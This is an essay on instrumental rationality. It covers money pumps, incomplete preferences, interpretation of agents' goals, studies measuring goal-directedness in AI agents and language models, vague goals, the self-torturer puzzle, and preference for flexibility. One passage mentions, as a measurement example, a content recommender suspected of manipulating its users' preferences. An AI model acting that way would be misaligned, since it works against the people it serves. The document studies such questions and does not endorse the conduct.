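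However, preferences with gaps are open to a money pump. Suppose the woman has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers her the album in exchange for both, then offers to give back only the egg in exchange for the album. Since she has no preference between the items in either exchange, she may accept both offers. She would then have only the egg, when she could have kept the dollar too.

Her preferences do not compel her to make these exchanges, unlike those of the woman with the fruit. Thornley proposes that she never choose anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. If she exchanges the egg and dollar for the album, this rule forbids her to exchange the album for the egg alone, because she likes the egg alone less than the egg and dollar she gave up, so she keeps the album. She could also refuse the first offer and keep the egg and dollar. Either way, she avoids the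 sure loss and never has to choose something over an option she prefers.

Thornley proves that this last point holds generally if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can reason backwards. Suppose the rule did make her act against a preference. Then she has turned down X, and the rule forbids her to choose Y because she prefers X to Y, leaving only Z, which she likes even less. By transitivity, she prefers X to both Y and Z. But then she could have foreseen that turning down X would lead only to things she liked less, and she would not have turned it down.

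Gustafsson's views suggest a reply. He accepts that a trader could not count on making money from preferences with gaps, since the woman might keep the album, but he thinks making both exchanges would be irrational. He also holds that if a sequence of choices is irrational and the person's preferences and beliefs are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational. If a gap makes each exchange permissible on its own, it seems that the gap itself must be irrational.

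However, Thornley's rule condemns one of the exchanges, giving up the album for the egg alone. This conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that only the options still available matter. The rule would allow someone who never had the dollar to make the same exchange, but Gustafsson thinks a dollar she can no longer get should make no difference. He also thinks that people who avoid money pumps by sticking to earlier plans face problems of their own. But it is not obviously unreasonable to refuse to settle for less than you gave up, and Thornley needs only that an agent can choose in this way. His argument is therefore a good one against the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must be open to sure loss.

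Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments on Thornley's post. He argued that every theorem has assumptions, and that people cannot list them all when they describe a theorem in ordinary English. He gave a short proof that an agent cannot have cyclical preferences if it puts a price on every possible change and no series of trades extracts money from it. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that ruling out cycles does not establish expected utility theory. Shah agreed that completeness needs a separate defence, and their remaining disagreement was mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

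Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that preferences are complete. For continuity, Gustafsson himself claims only something close to a money-pump argument. If incomplete preferences can be rational, his case against cyclic preferences still holds, but the case for the rest of expected utility theory is much weaker.

Defenders of consistency can drop the requirement that preferences be complete and keep much of their view, since most of them already ask only that a person could fill the gaps in her preferences coherently. Many theorists represent such a person with a set of utility functions rather than one. For the woman, one function might assign 10 to the egg and 5 to the album, and another might assign 5 to the egg and 10 to the album, with both adding 1 for a dollar. She prefers one option to another when every function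 ranks it higher. Both functions rank the egg with the dollar above the egg alone, but they rank the egg and the album in opposite orders, so she has no preference between those two. An observer can then fault her for throwing away the dollar without assuming that she has decided how much the album is worth to her.

### Thoma on desires and stability

In her doctoral dissertation, *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) asks what makes inconsistency a failure of instrumental rationality. She believes that defenders of the consistency axioms use two different standards without noticing. They measure success by preferences between whole outcomes when they say that people should choose what they prefer. But when they say that a money pump harms someone, they rely on that person's more basic desires for particular features of those outcomes, such as having money.

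Thoma argues that the money pump fails if preferences between outcomes are the standard, and that basic desires explain the harm much better. The woman with the fruit wanted money, lost some, and got nothing else she wanted in return. Thoma accepts that this is often irrational, but denies that the woman must therefore give up her cyclical preferences. The woman could act against one of them when it is about to cost her money, or adjust it temporarily. For example, when the trader offers to sell back the apples, she could refuse, keep the bananas, and still prefer apples to bananas the next day.

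Refusing the apples would be a mistake if rationality required her always to follow her preferences, but Thoma thinks this requirement is hard to justify once basic desires are the standard. A person's desires may permit several rankings of her options. For example, the coffee drinker wants a sweet taste and less sugar, and these desires may not determine how she should rank the three cups. If she is about to incur a loss by following one ranking, she can follow another.

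Thoma's best case for the axioms is that some people want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations. Ranking the cups differently whenever trouble threatens would frustrate that desire, so people who have it have an instrumental reason to obey the axioms. People without it have no such reason, and Thoma concludes that instrumental rationality permits them to do much that standard decision theory forbids.

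A defender of the axioms could answer that nearly everyone wants this kind of stability, since it is hard to make plans if you can't predict your own choices. That may be true, but then the authority of the axioms would depend on something people want. An observer would have to know at least that an agent wants stability before criticising her for inconsistency.

Thoma's position would be harder to defend if basic desires were just preferences. Perhaps to want money is just to prefer outcomes in which you have more of it, other things being equal. Then the two standards might not differ. But anyone who holds this view must still explain why losing three cents is a special failure for a woman who would have preferred something else whatever she ended up with. The natural explanation is that she wanted the money and gave it up for nothing, which is very close to Thoma's own explanation.

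Even if everyone should have consistent preferences, consistency may not be enough. Thoma argues that preferences can misrepresent what a person desires, for instance when she is tempted. Suppose the coffee drinker now ranks three lumps above two and two above one, so that no trader can exploit her. If she mainly wants to cut down on sugar, and has this ranking only because the smell of coffee tempts her, she will consistently choose the wrong cup. An observer who knows only her ranking will find no fault with her choice.

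## The view that goals and rationality are attributed together

The observer of the coffee drinker knew her ranking, but in practice nobody sees a ranking directly. An observer sees her put three lumps of sugar in her cup and has to work out, from this and whatever else she does and says, both what she wants and how well she is pursuing it.

A single act does not settle what an agent wants or how rational she is. The chess player who gives away her queen may be helping the child, but she may also have overlooked a bishop or seen a trap that the spectator has missed. Each explanation combines a goal, some beliefs and a level of skill, and changing one usually means changing another. If the spectator assumes that she wants to win, he has to explain the move as either a blunder or a trap. If he assumes instead that she plays well and sees the whole board, he has to find a goal that losing the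 queen would serve.

Some philosophers conclude that an interpreter assigns beliefs, goals and a degree of rationality all at once, and keeps the combination that makes the best sense of everything the person does. The best argument for this is that the other views seem to rely on it. Someone who thinks we must know a person's goals first needs a way to discover them. The spectator could ask the player, but her answer helps him only if she understood the question, knows what she wants and has some reason to tell the truth. To use her answer, he must already assume something about her beliefs, goals and rationality. Starting from preferences doesn't avoid the problem. Ramsey's method of measuring how much the holidaymaker values Bangkok assumes that she ranks lotteries coherently.

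This view can also answer Korsgaard's worry about the smoker. The interpreter has to explain both the moment when she lights the cigarette and the rest of her week, in which she threw out her ashtrays, bought nicotine patches and told her friends she was quitting. A steady goal of quitting and one lapse explain this better than a goal that disappears for five minutes and then returns. The interpreter can therefore call her irrational when a lapse explains her behavior better than any goal that would excuse it.

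### Davidson and Lewis on interpretation

Davidson came to this view through language. Suppose an interpreter meets a speaker of an unfamiliar language and notices that she utters a certain sentence whenever it rains. She accepts the sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes about the weather. The interpreter could work out either the meaning or the belief from the other, but he knows neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that most of her beliefs are true, as far as he can judge, and that they mostly fit together. He can then take the sentence to mean that it is raining. Davidson later extended the approach to desires, modeling it on Ramsey's method for deriving a person's probabilities and utilities from the same set of choices.

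Davidson thought charity was a requirement for interpreting anyone, not a generous choice by the interpreter. The speaker can be wrong about whether it is raining only if she knows a good deal about rain, for instance that it is wet and falls from the sky. If nearly all the beliefs an interpreter attributed to her were false or contradictory, he would have no grounds for thinking they were about rain, or that she had beliefs at all. Similarly, we can recognise the traveller's cycle of London, Dubai and Singapore as a mistake because her other preferences make sense. If all her preferences were cyclical, we could not say what she preferred.

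In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how his body moves and what affects it, and want to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis proposes several principles that the answer should satisfy. One, which he calls the rationalization principle, is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Another, a version of charity, is that Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given the life he has had.

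This differs from assuming that Karl is mostly right. If someone taught him the wrong way to move a knight, Lewis's interpreter should expect him to have a false belief about knights. Lewis's charity also applies directly to desires. Without it, an interpreter could explain the chess player's sacrifice by saying that she wanted to lose her queen for its own sake. In 1983 Lewis wrote that an interpretation can fit someone's behaviour perfectly and still be wrong, because it gives him perverse beliefs and desires whose effects on his behaviour cancel out.

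One might object that the interpreter now needs a view about what people ought to want, which many defenders of instrumental rationality hoped to avoid. The objection has some force, but Lewis uses that view to find out what Karl wants, not to criticise him for it. An interpreter can expect people to want food and company and still accept, given strong enough evidence, that a particular person doesn't want company.

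### Whether goals are real states or useful descriptions

Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as we do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and then predict that it will do what would best achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. Someone playing against a chess computer can't practically use the physical stance, and few players know enough about the program to use the design stance. But they can predict many of its moves by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules.

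Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Nothing inside the system has to match them one by one. He recalled a programmer who complained that a rival chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful and, in Dennett's view, true, although the program contained no such rule and the tendency emerged from many other rules.

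Lewis was more of a realist. He thought beliefs and desires are inner states, presumably of the brain, that cause behaviour in the way our ordinary psychology describes. Karl would have them even if nobody ever interpreted him. Davidson is harder to place. In 1963 he argued that a person's reasons for acting are also causes of the action, and he never gave this up. But he also thought an ideally informed interpreter could discover everything about what someone believes and wants, so no further fact about them could be hidden in the brain.

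The difference matters when two interpretations fit equally well. Lewis expected this to happen only in the details, and thought that if it went further, we had not yet found all the principles of interpretation. Davidson often compared such cases to measuring a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, which gives different numbers for the same facts. Dennett was readier to accept that two interpretations could really conflict, perhaps even in some of their predictions, with no deeper fact to decide between them. If he is right, there may sometimes be no answer to whether the chess player blundered or was being kind, however much we learn about her.

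Lewis also thought decision theory was a tidied-up version of ordinary psychology, "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the two differ more than that. We explain why someone reaches for a mug by saying that she wants coffee. Decision theory requires preferences about something much more specific, such as drinking coffee in the morning when she is not running late and there is enough left for her flatmate. Thoma thinks people often choose rationally without such detailed attitudes. She therefore treats the preferences in decision theory as descriptions of choices, from which we can infer broader desires that are mental states. This is a reasonable compromise because it lets an interpreter use a precise utility function for prediction without claiming that it exists in anyone's head.

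Dennett's view has the opposite problem of making goals seem too common. The forum post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* considers a robot that does nothing but twitch. We could say that it wants exactly the effects its twitches have, but this would predict its behaviour no better than saying that it will twitch again. The post therefore proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. A looser version in the same post requires only that treating the system this way is the best way for a particular observer to predict it. One commenter objected that many people without technical knowledge have no better model of a laptop than that it has goals. The looser version therefore makes goal-directedness depend partly on the observer's ignorance.

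### What one-year-olds expect

Developmental psychologists have tested whether infants interpret behaviour in this way. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) argued that an infant who attributes a goal to a rational agent should expect the agent to pursue that goal by the most sensible means in a new situation. Csibra, who helped to run the experiment, describes it in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). Twelve-month-olds repeatedly watched an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle and came to rest beside another ball. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the infants two events, one in which the ball made the same jump over empty space and one in which it took a new, straight path.

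Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. If these infants had learned only how the ball moved, they should have looked longer at the straight path, because they had already seen the jump many times. Instead, they looked longer at the jump. A second group had first watched the ball make the same jump with the obstacle behind the ball, out of the way. These infants did not look longer at the jump in the test, so the first group was not simply surprised by a jump over nothing. In a later study, according to Csibra, nine-month-olds behaved like the twelve-month-olds.

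Csibra explains the results by proposing that infants relate an action to its end state and the physical surroundings, and accept the end state as a goal only if the action is an efficient way to reach it. Infants should then be able to infer any one of the three from the other two. In a further experiment, twelve-month-olds watched a large ball follow a small one, detouring around a gap too narrow for the large ball, before both left the screen. The infants never saw the small ball get caught. But when the experimenters widened the gap, the infants looked longer if the large ball still took the detour, and when the small ball later stopped in view, they looked longer if the large ball went past it.

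Psychologists disagree about how much the infants understand. The original paper said that infants took Dennett's intentional stance, which includes attributing mental states. Csibra later argued that they could link actions, obstacles and end states without any idea of beliefs or desires. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) argue that infants do infer an agent's mental states and expect it to act rationally on them. On either view, infants treat how well an action suits a goal as part of their evidence for that goal, so they don't identify the goal first and then assess the action. These findings are good evidence about how people interpret one another, but they don't show whether the goals people attribute are real, since the balls had none.

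### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. This is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves towards it 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. We calculate the mouse's score as follows.

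1. Choose a utility function. Here, getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1.
2. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the mouse except how successful it is. In this example, each such policy moves towards the cheese with a fixed probability p = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). The number β is called the rationality parameter. When β is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it gets the cheese more and more reliably.
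3. Find the policy on this list that best predicts what the mouse really does, scoring each prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the mouse's actual move. The best is the one with β = ln 2, for which p = 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. Its score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
4. Subtract the score of a random guess, which is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

The mouse therefore scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would be perfectly predictable, so the prediction of its move would score ln 1 = 0. Its total would be 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves. The maximum rises with the number and variety of choices, because a longer record can provide more evidence that success was not an accident.

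The calculation resembles what Davidson and Lewis asked of an interpreter, because a goal and a degree of rationality, β, are evaluated together by how well they fit the behaviour. But β can also be negative. A mouse that moves towards the cheese only 20% of the time has β = −ln 2 and gets the same score, 0.19, as one that does so 80% of the time. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and think it fits with measuring how unlikely a performance is to be an accident. They mention that one could instead give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance.

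The unsigned score would be an absurd measure of instrumental rationality, because a mouse that wanted cheese and always ran from it would get the highest score while failing as badly as possible. A high score means that the utility function is useful for predicting what the mouse will do, but judging the mouse's rationality also requires knowing whether it is trying to get the cheese or avoid it.

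### When the goal is unknown

Often we don't know which utility function to test. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that we suspect of trying to influence its users' preferences, though we can't say in what direction. They propose stating a class of utility functions, calculating the score for each and keeping the highest. In practice, a program adjusts the utility function and β together until it can no longer improve the prediction. It may stop before finding the best pair, so the result is only a lower bound on the highest score.

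Suppose we know that the mouse cares only about whether it gets the cheese, if it cares about anything. Changing the scale or zero point of a utility function does not affect the score, so the only cases are that the mouse may prefer cheese, prefer no cheese, or be indifferent. Indifference predicts random movement and scores 0. Each of the other two scores 0.19, so that is the mouse's score when its goal is unknown.

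The two explanations make exactly the same predictions. Either the mouse likes cheese and is fairly good at getting it, or it dislikes cheese and is fairly bad at avoiding it. Lewis's principle of charity would favour the first, because mice need food and we should expect them to want it. The calculation itself gives no reason to choose between them, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that a similar ambiguity affects any attempt to infer goals and rationality from behaviour alone.

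The choice of class settles a good deal in advance. Consider a mouse that always moves left. It finds the cheese half the time, so if utility can depend only on the cheese, it scores 0. But suppose we let utility depend on which side the cheese was on as well. The class then includes a mouse that wants cheese on the left and wants to avoid cheese on the right, which describes this one perfectly. The definition gives these scores:

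| What the mouse does | Utility depends on getting the cheese | Utility depends on getting the cheese and on its side |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

Whoever picks the class of utility functions decides which differences the mouse could care about, as with the party guest and his apples. MacDermott and colleagues note that if utility may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces. If the class is too narrow, a system pursuing something we did not think to include may score close to 0. They conclude that the score measures how much evidence of goals a set of variables provides, so a low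 score does not show that a system has no goals.

One of their experiments shows that the best-scoring goal may not be the agent's actual goal. They used a grid in which an agent earns a reward for reaching certain squares and loses points for falling off a cliff. As they added more goal squares, an optimal agent's score for the true reward fell, because it became easier to reach one by accident. Its score stayed high when the utility function was treated as unknown. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that assigned value only to those squares predicted its behavior better than the true reward did. An interpreter who chose the best-scoring goal would have concluded that the agent did not care about the other squares, when in fact it just had no need to visit them.

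Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, measure a policy's goal-directedness without having to find a single best goal. They compare two ways of generating a policy. The first picks a policy at random, and the second picks a reward function at random and then takes a policy that is close to optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probability under the second method to its probability under the first. If the two methods are equally likely to have been used and a classifier estimates an 80% chance that the policy came from the second, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

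In small artificial environments with ten states and four actions, Xu and Rivera found that random policies were more likely than optimised ones to stay in the same state forever, which made this a useful clue for telling them apart. They also proposed comparing ordinary reward functions with sparse ones, which reward only a few states and should therefore favour policies that look further ahead. For language models, they trained some copies on every word-piece of a text and others on only one or ten, and a classifier could use the models' internal activity to partly distinguish the two groups. This result is weaker evidence about goals, since it mainly shows that the two kinds of training leave different traces. The method also still requires the researcher to choose how likely each goal is, instead of choosing a class of possible goals.

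Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. They also object that the usual models treat other agents as part of a passive environment, although a mouse competing with another for the cheese may move away as a bluff. They think goal-directedness scores measure how well a model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

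This conclusion is right about the choice of model but somewhat overstated. Once two researchers agree on the variables and the class of utility functions, they should get the same score for the same mouse, whatever they think of the mouse. Dennett could also accept most of what Rajcic and Søgaard say and reply that a pattern can be real even if we have to decide which patterns to look for.

### Separating goals from skill and belief

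An agent that does badly at a task may lack the skill or may not be trying, and prediction scores often don't distinguish the two. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) separate them by measuring skill first. They asked language models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, whose heights the models could only measure imprecisely. They also tested how accurately each model could estimate one block's height when that was its only task, and used the result to calculate how tall a tower the model would build if it used its skill fully. If a model would average 17 cm at full skill, a random choice of blocks averages 15 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

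Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the job. An interpreter who saw only the towers might have attributed this to poor skill. However, the method works only because the experimenters set the goal. A model that scores 0.5 might be pursuing the tallest tower half-heartedly, or succeeding very well at building a decent tower with little effort.

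False beliefs can also make a sensible agent look incompetent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square. They then trained a second program to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where the model represented itself, the walls and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The evidence is weaker if a random wrong move would often have suited the reconstructed map too, which could be the case when there are only four possible moves.

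In another test, Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on the grid. The model picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. We could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, or that it had one goal and was easily distracted. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games, which is compatible with either description. Dennett would probably choose whichever description better predicted the model's behavior on new grids.

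A realist like Lewis would want to know what inside the model causes its moves. Arghal and colleagues tried to find out by replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect. The map they recovered may therefore be a good description of what the model represents without guiding its moves.

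## The view that vague or undiscovered goals can still guide action

A chess player's goal may be too vague to rank every possible result, even though an interpreter who tests utility functions against her moves treats it as if it did. She may want to give a child a good game without having decided how hard to try or how much she would mind losing. A spectator can still see that checkmating him in four moves would serve this goal poorly, and so would giving him all her pieces.

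On this view, a goal can guide an agent by ruling out some actions, even if it does not rank the rest. Something similar may be true of a person who doesn't yet know what she will want. She has no complete utility function to maximise, but some ways of preparing for her future tastes are better than others.

### Tenenbaum on goals that leave things open

In *Rational Powers in Action*, Tenenbaum (2020) built a theory of instrumental rationality around goals that people do not fully specify in advance. He starts from what people are doing over a period of time, not from what they prefer at a given moment. Someone writing a book, for example, is pursuing a goal that leaves open how good and how long the book must be and when she must finish it. He thinks all our goals are like this.

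Tenenbaum's main example, set out briefly in *Precis of rational powers in action* (2023), is baking a cake. The baker whips the eggs, then stops to listen to the radio. She can't listen for too long or the eggs will turn to mush. But one more millisecond never seems to make the difference between a good enough cake and a failure, and at every moment she would rather hear a little more. If she always does what she prefers at that moment, she will never bake the cake.

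Tenenbaum concludes that her goal permits her to stop listening even while she would prefer to go on, and requires her to use this permission at some point, but not at any particular moment. She acts rationally if she stops when she has clearly heard a fair amount of radio and clearly still has enough time to make an acceptable cake. She acts irrationally if she is still listening when it is clearly too late.

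So she can be irrational over a whole afternoon without being irrational at any moment in it. Gustafsson relied on the opposite principle in his work on money pumps, that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice unless the person's preferences or beliefs are at fault. Tenenbaum judges the whole activity. If someone worked on a book from 2010 to 2020, whether she pursued that goal rationally depends on what she did throughout those years, and one lazy day in 2014 need not count against her.

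Tenenbaum also thinks his theory sets a more reasonable ideal than maximising utility at every moment. A commuter daydreams on the subway and arrives at work on time. She could have graded a paper, read a book or moved to a slightly better seat, and if any of these had greater utility, she fell short of the maximising standard. Tenenbaum thinks she was perfectly rational, because she was going to work and got there without any problem. In his view, a theory of instrumental rationality should not dictate what people care about. If it must allow someone to prefer the destruction of the university to scratching a finger, it should also allow her to want a good cake without deciding exactly how good.

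The blog post *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) doubts that people have vague goals. It finds it strange to aim at some vague level of sufficiency when writing a book, and argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, since less pain is always better and there is no threshold. Many goals are graded in this way, but that leaves much unsettled when two of them conflict. A writer may want her book to be better and also want to finish it sooner, with no view about how much improvement would justify another month. Tenenbaum asks whether it is better to read 3,182 novels and barely do one's job, or to read 3,181 and do it slightly more conscientiously. Most people have no answer, but they still manage to read novels and keep their jobs.

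People plainly have some preferences, and Tenenbaum thinks their goals generate them, but only in some cases. A person building a house should prefer bricks to straw, even if a straw house would be acceptable. Someone who hikes for the scenery and the exercise should prefer a trail that is better for both. Money and health help with almost any goal and come with more detailed rankings, so Tenenbaum is willing to borrow from decision theory there. But if someone discovers that marathon training is ruining her singing, his theory requires only that she modify or abandon one of these goals. Thornley allows gaps in preferences, but that would not satisfy Tenenbaum, who thinks a theory of rationality should not start from preferences.

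One might worry that the baker could escape criticism by listening to the radio until six o'clock and then announcing that she no longer wants a cake. In a similar case from Tenenbaum, two cowards looking for the Holy Grail learn that a murderous rabbit is in their way. Sticker keeps his goal but never gets past the rabbit, so he violates the means-end requirement. Shifter gives up the goal as soon as she hears about the rabbit, as she does whenever she meets danger, so she never violates it. Tenenbaum still thinks she falls short of ideal rationality, because her cowardice limits her capacity to pursue whatever goals she adopts. He can therefore criticise a habit of dropping goals without claiming, as Korsgaard does, that we are required to have certain goals.

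### The self-torturer

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, devised a case in which a vague goal conflicts with a precise reward. In the version in Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Alice wears a machine that passes an electric current through her body, with a dial that runs from 0 to 1,000. She first experiments freely with the settings, and then the dial goes back to 0. Once a week after that, she may turn it up one notch and receive $10,000. She can never turn it down, and she must live with the current for the rest of her life.

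Quinn supposes that Alice cannot feel any difference between neighbouring notches, so each week she seems to have a good reason to take the money. If she always does, then after about nineteen years she will have $10 million and be in such agony that she would give it all back to return to 0. Her preferences form a cycle because she prefers each notch to the one below it, up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000.

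As Voorhoeve and Binmore point out, decision theorists would tell her that her preferences are irrational and that she should revise at least one of them. They would not advise her to keep turning the dial. Once she had revised her preferences, there would be a last notch at which she may stop, and going any further would be a mistake.

Tenenbaum thinks nothing is wrong with Alice's preferences and that no such notch exists. She wants money and a relatively pain-free life, and the second goal is vague. Because of that goal, she may stop at some notch even though she would prefer the next one, and she must stop before the pain becomes serious. She could decide in advance to stop at notch 10, much as a novelist might commit to writing 2,000 words a week. Stopping at 9 or 12 might have been just as rational.

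Tenenbaum's main argument concerns a person who gets only one offer. Suppose a woman's back already hurts as much as the machine would at some high notch. A company offers her $100,000, Tenenbaum's figure for each step, to test a cosmetic product that will raise her pain to the level of the next notch. She cannot tell the two levels apart, and she wants the money for a new kitchen. It seems absurd to call her irrational for accepting. Yet if Alice would be irrational to turn the dial from that notch, decision theorists must say the same about this woman, as long as the two have the same wealth and preferences, a condition Tenenbaum adds in the blog post *Rational Powers in Action III*. He can treat them differently because only a long series of offers threatens the goal of a relatively pain-free life.

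The argument owes much of its appeal to the claim that the two levels feel the same. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that this can't be true of every pair of neighbouring notches as Alice goes up the dial. Suppose she records how often she would call each notch "no discomfort", "mild pain" and so on. If every notch had the same record as the one before it, notch 1,000 would have the same record as notch 0. So at least one step must change how she feels, if only by changing the chances. They give this illustration:

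| | Notch 10 | Notch 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Money received | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Chance of no discomfort at a given time | 82% | 81% |
| Chance of slight discomfort at a given time | 18% | 19% |

Alice now has to ask whether $10,000 is worth one more percentage point of slight discomfort, and it may well be. At higher notches, she might be offered the same sum for a greater chance of terrible pain at any moment for the rest of her life, and refusing would not be absurd, even for the woman with the bad back. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest that a common shortcut misleads Alice. People comparing two options often ignore the ways they look similar, and the psychologist Amos Tversky used this habit to lead experimental subjects into cyclic preferences. Alice ignores the pain at each step because it has hardly changed, but she can't ignore it when she compares notch 0 with notch 1,000.

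Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a similar solution in 1997. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman object that Alice may care only about how she feels now, and not about how often she would describe the same notch differently. They also offer a parallel case with no hidden differences between the steps, in which each cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. She thinks the next cigarette is worth the risk but a lifetime of smoking is not. Since she faces the same trade-off every time, there is no stage at which the risk starts to outweigh the pleasure and she ought to stop. An orthodox theorist would have to tell her that either a single cigarette is not worth the risk or a lifetime of them is. Many people would find both answers too strict.

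Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends the orthodox theory of instrumental rationality by comparing vague goals to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, but if it never did, five grains would be a heap. Elson considers a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, or pile of stones, before night falls in ten hours. Suppose that a cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units of utility to him, and that moving each stone takes half an hour and means giving up 4 units' worth of television. He should watch television for two and a half hours and then start, for a net gain of 200 − 60 = 140 units. If it is vague how many stones make a cairn, it is also vague when he should start, but Elson thinks it is still false that he can always put it off for another half hour.

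Elson also gives Alice a precise utility function. Each notch brings money worth 5 units, and the pain at a given notch subtracts roughly 1.333 raised to the power of the notch number. Going from notch 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 units of pain, and going from 10 to 11 adds about 5.9, which is more than the money is worth, so she should stop at 10. By notch 16 she would be worse off than if she had never started. A real person's preferences would not be so exact. Elson allows that it might be indeterminate, or impossible to know, which step is the first bad one, but he insists that there is one.

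This is a good reply to the claim that Alice's case refutes decision theory, though the smoker remains a difficulty, and it doesn't threaten the idea that a vague goal can guide action. Suppose we represent Alice's goal with many utility functions, some highest at notch 8 and others at notch 14. On all of them, notch 1,000 is a bad place to end up, and she should take at least the first few payments. Elson and Tenenbaum could both advise her to pick a notch from 8 to 14 and stop there. They would still disagree about whether a further, unknowable fact made one of those notches the best.

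### Keeping options open

Tenenbaum's baker at least knows that she wants a cake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a dinner several months away may not know whether she will want salad or steak. If she were certain she would want steak, a restaurant that served both would be no better for her than a steakhouse. So if she prefers the restaurant with both dishes over either a steakhouse or a salad bar, she seems to be allowing for either taste.

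Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this observation into a theory. He considered people who choose a menu now and an option from it later, and who never think a menu worse than a smaller one it contains. He showed when their preferences between menus are the same as those of someone uncertain about her future tastes. In the form used by Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, the value of a menu M is

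V(M) = p₁·max u₁(x) + p₂·max u₂(x) + …

Here p₁ is the probability that she will have the first taste, u₁ is her utility function if she does, and max u₁(x) is the utility of the best option on the menu according to that taste. She expects to learn her taste before she makes the second choice.

Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to have either of two tastes. Option a is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, b is worth 0 and 10, and c is worth 6 under both. If she has to choose now, she should choose c, which averages 6, while a and b average only 5. But if she can keep both a and b open until she learns her taste, she will get 10 whichever it is.

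Now double the numbers for the first taste. This makes a worth 20, b worth 0 and c worth 12 under that taste, and it changes none of her preferences within it, including those between lotteries. Yet the averages change:

| What she does now | Average with the original numbers | Average with the first taste doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a | 5 | 10 |
| Chooses b | 5 | 5 |
| Chooses c | 6 | 9 |
| Keeps a and b open | 10 | 15 |

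Option a now beats c, although we have learned nothing new about either taste. To advise her, we need a common scale for weighing a unit of utility under one taste against a unit under the other. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not supply one. Option c is best only if we multiply the first taste's numbers by a factor between 2/3 and 3/2. Above that range she should choose a, and below it b.

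The advice to keep a and b open does not depend on the scale, because it gives her the best option under each taste. No change of units could make a single option better than keeping both. We could also tell her to prefer c to any option that is worse under both tastes. An adviser can give this advice without knowing how the tastes compare or how likely they are, as long as he knows that each is possible.

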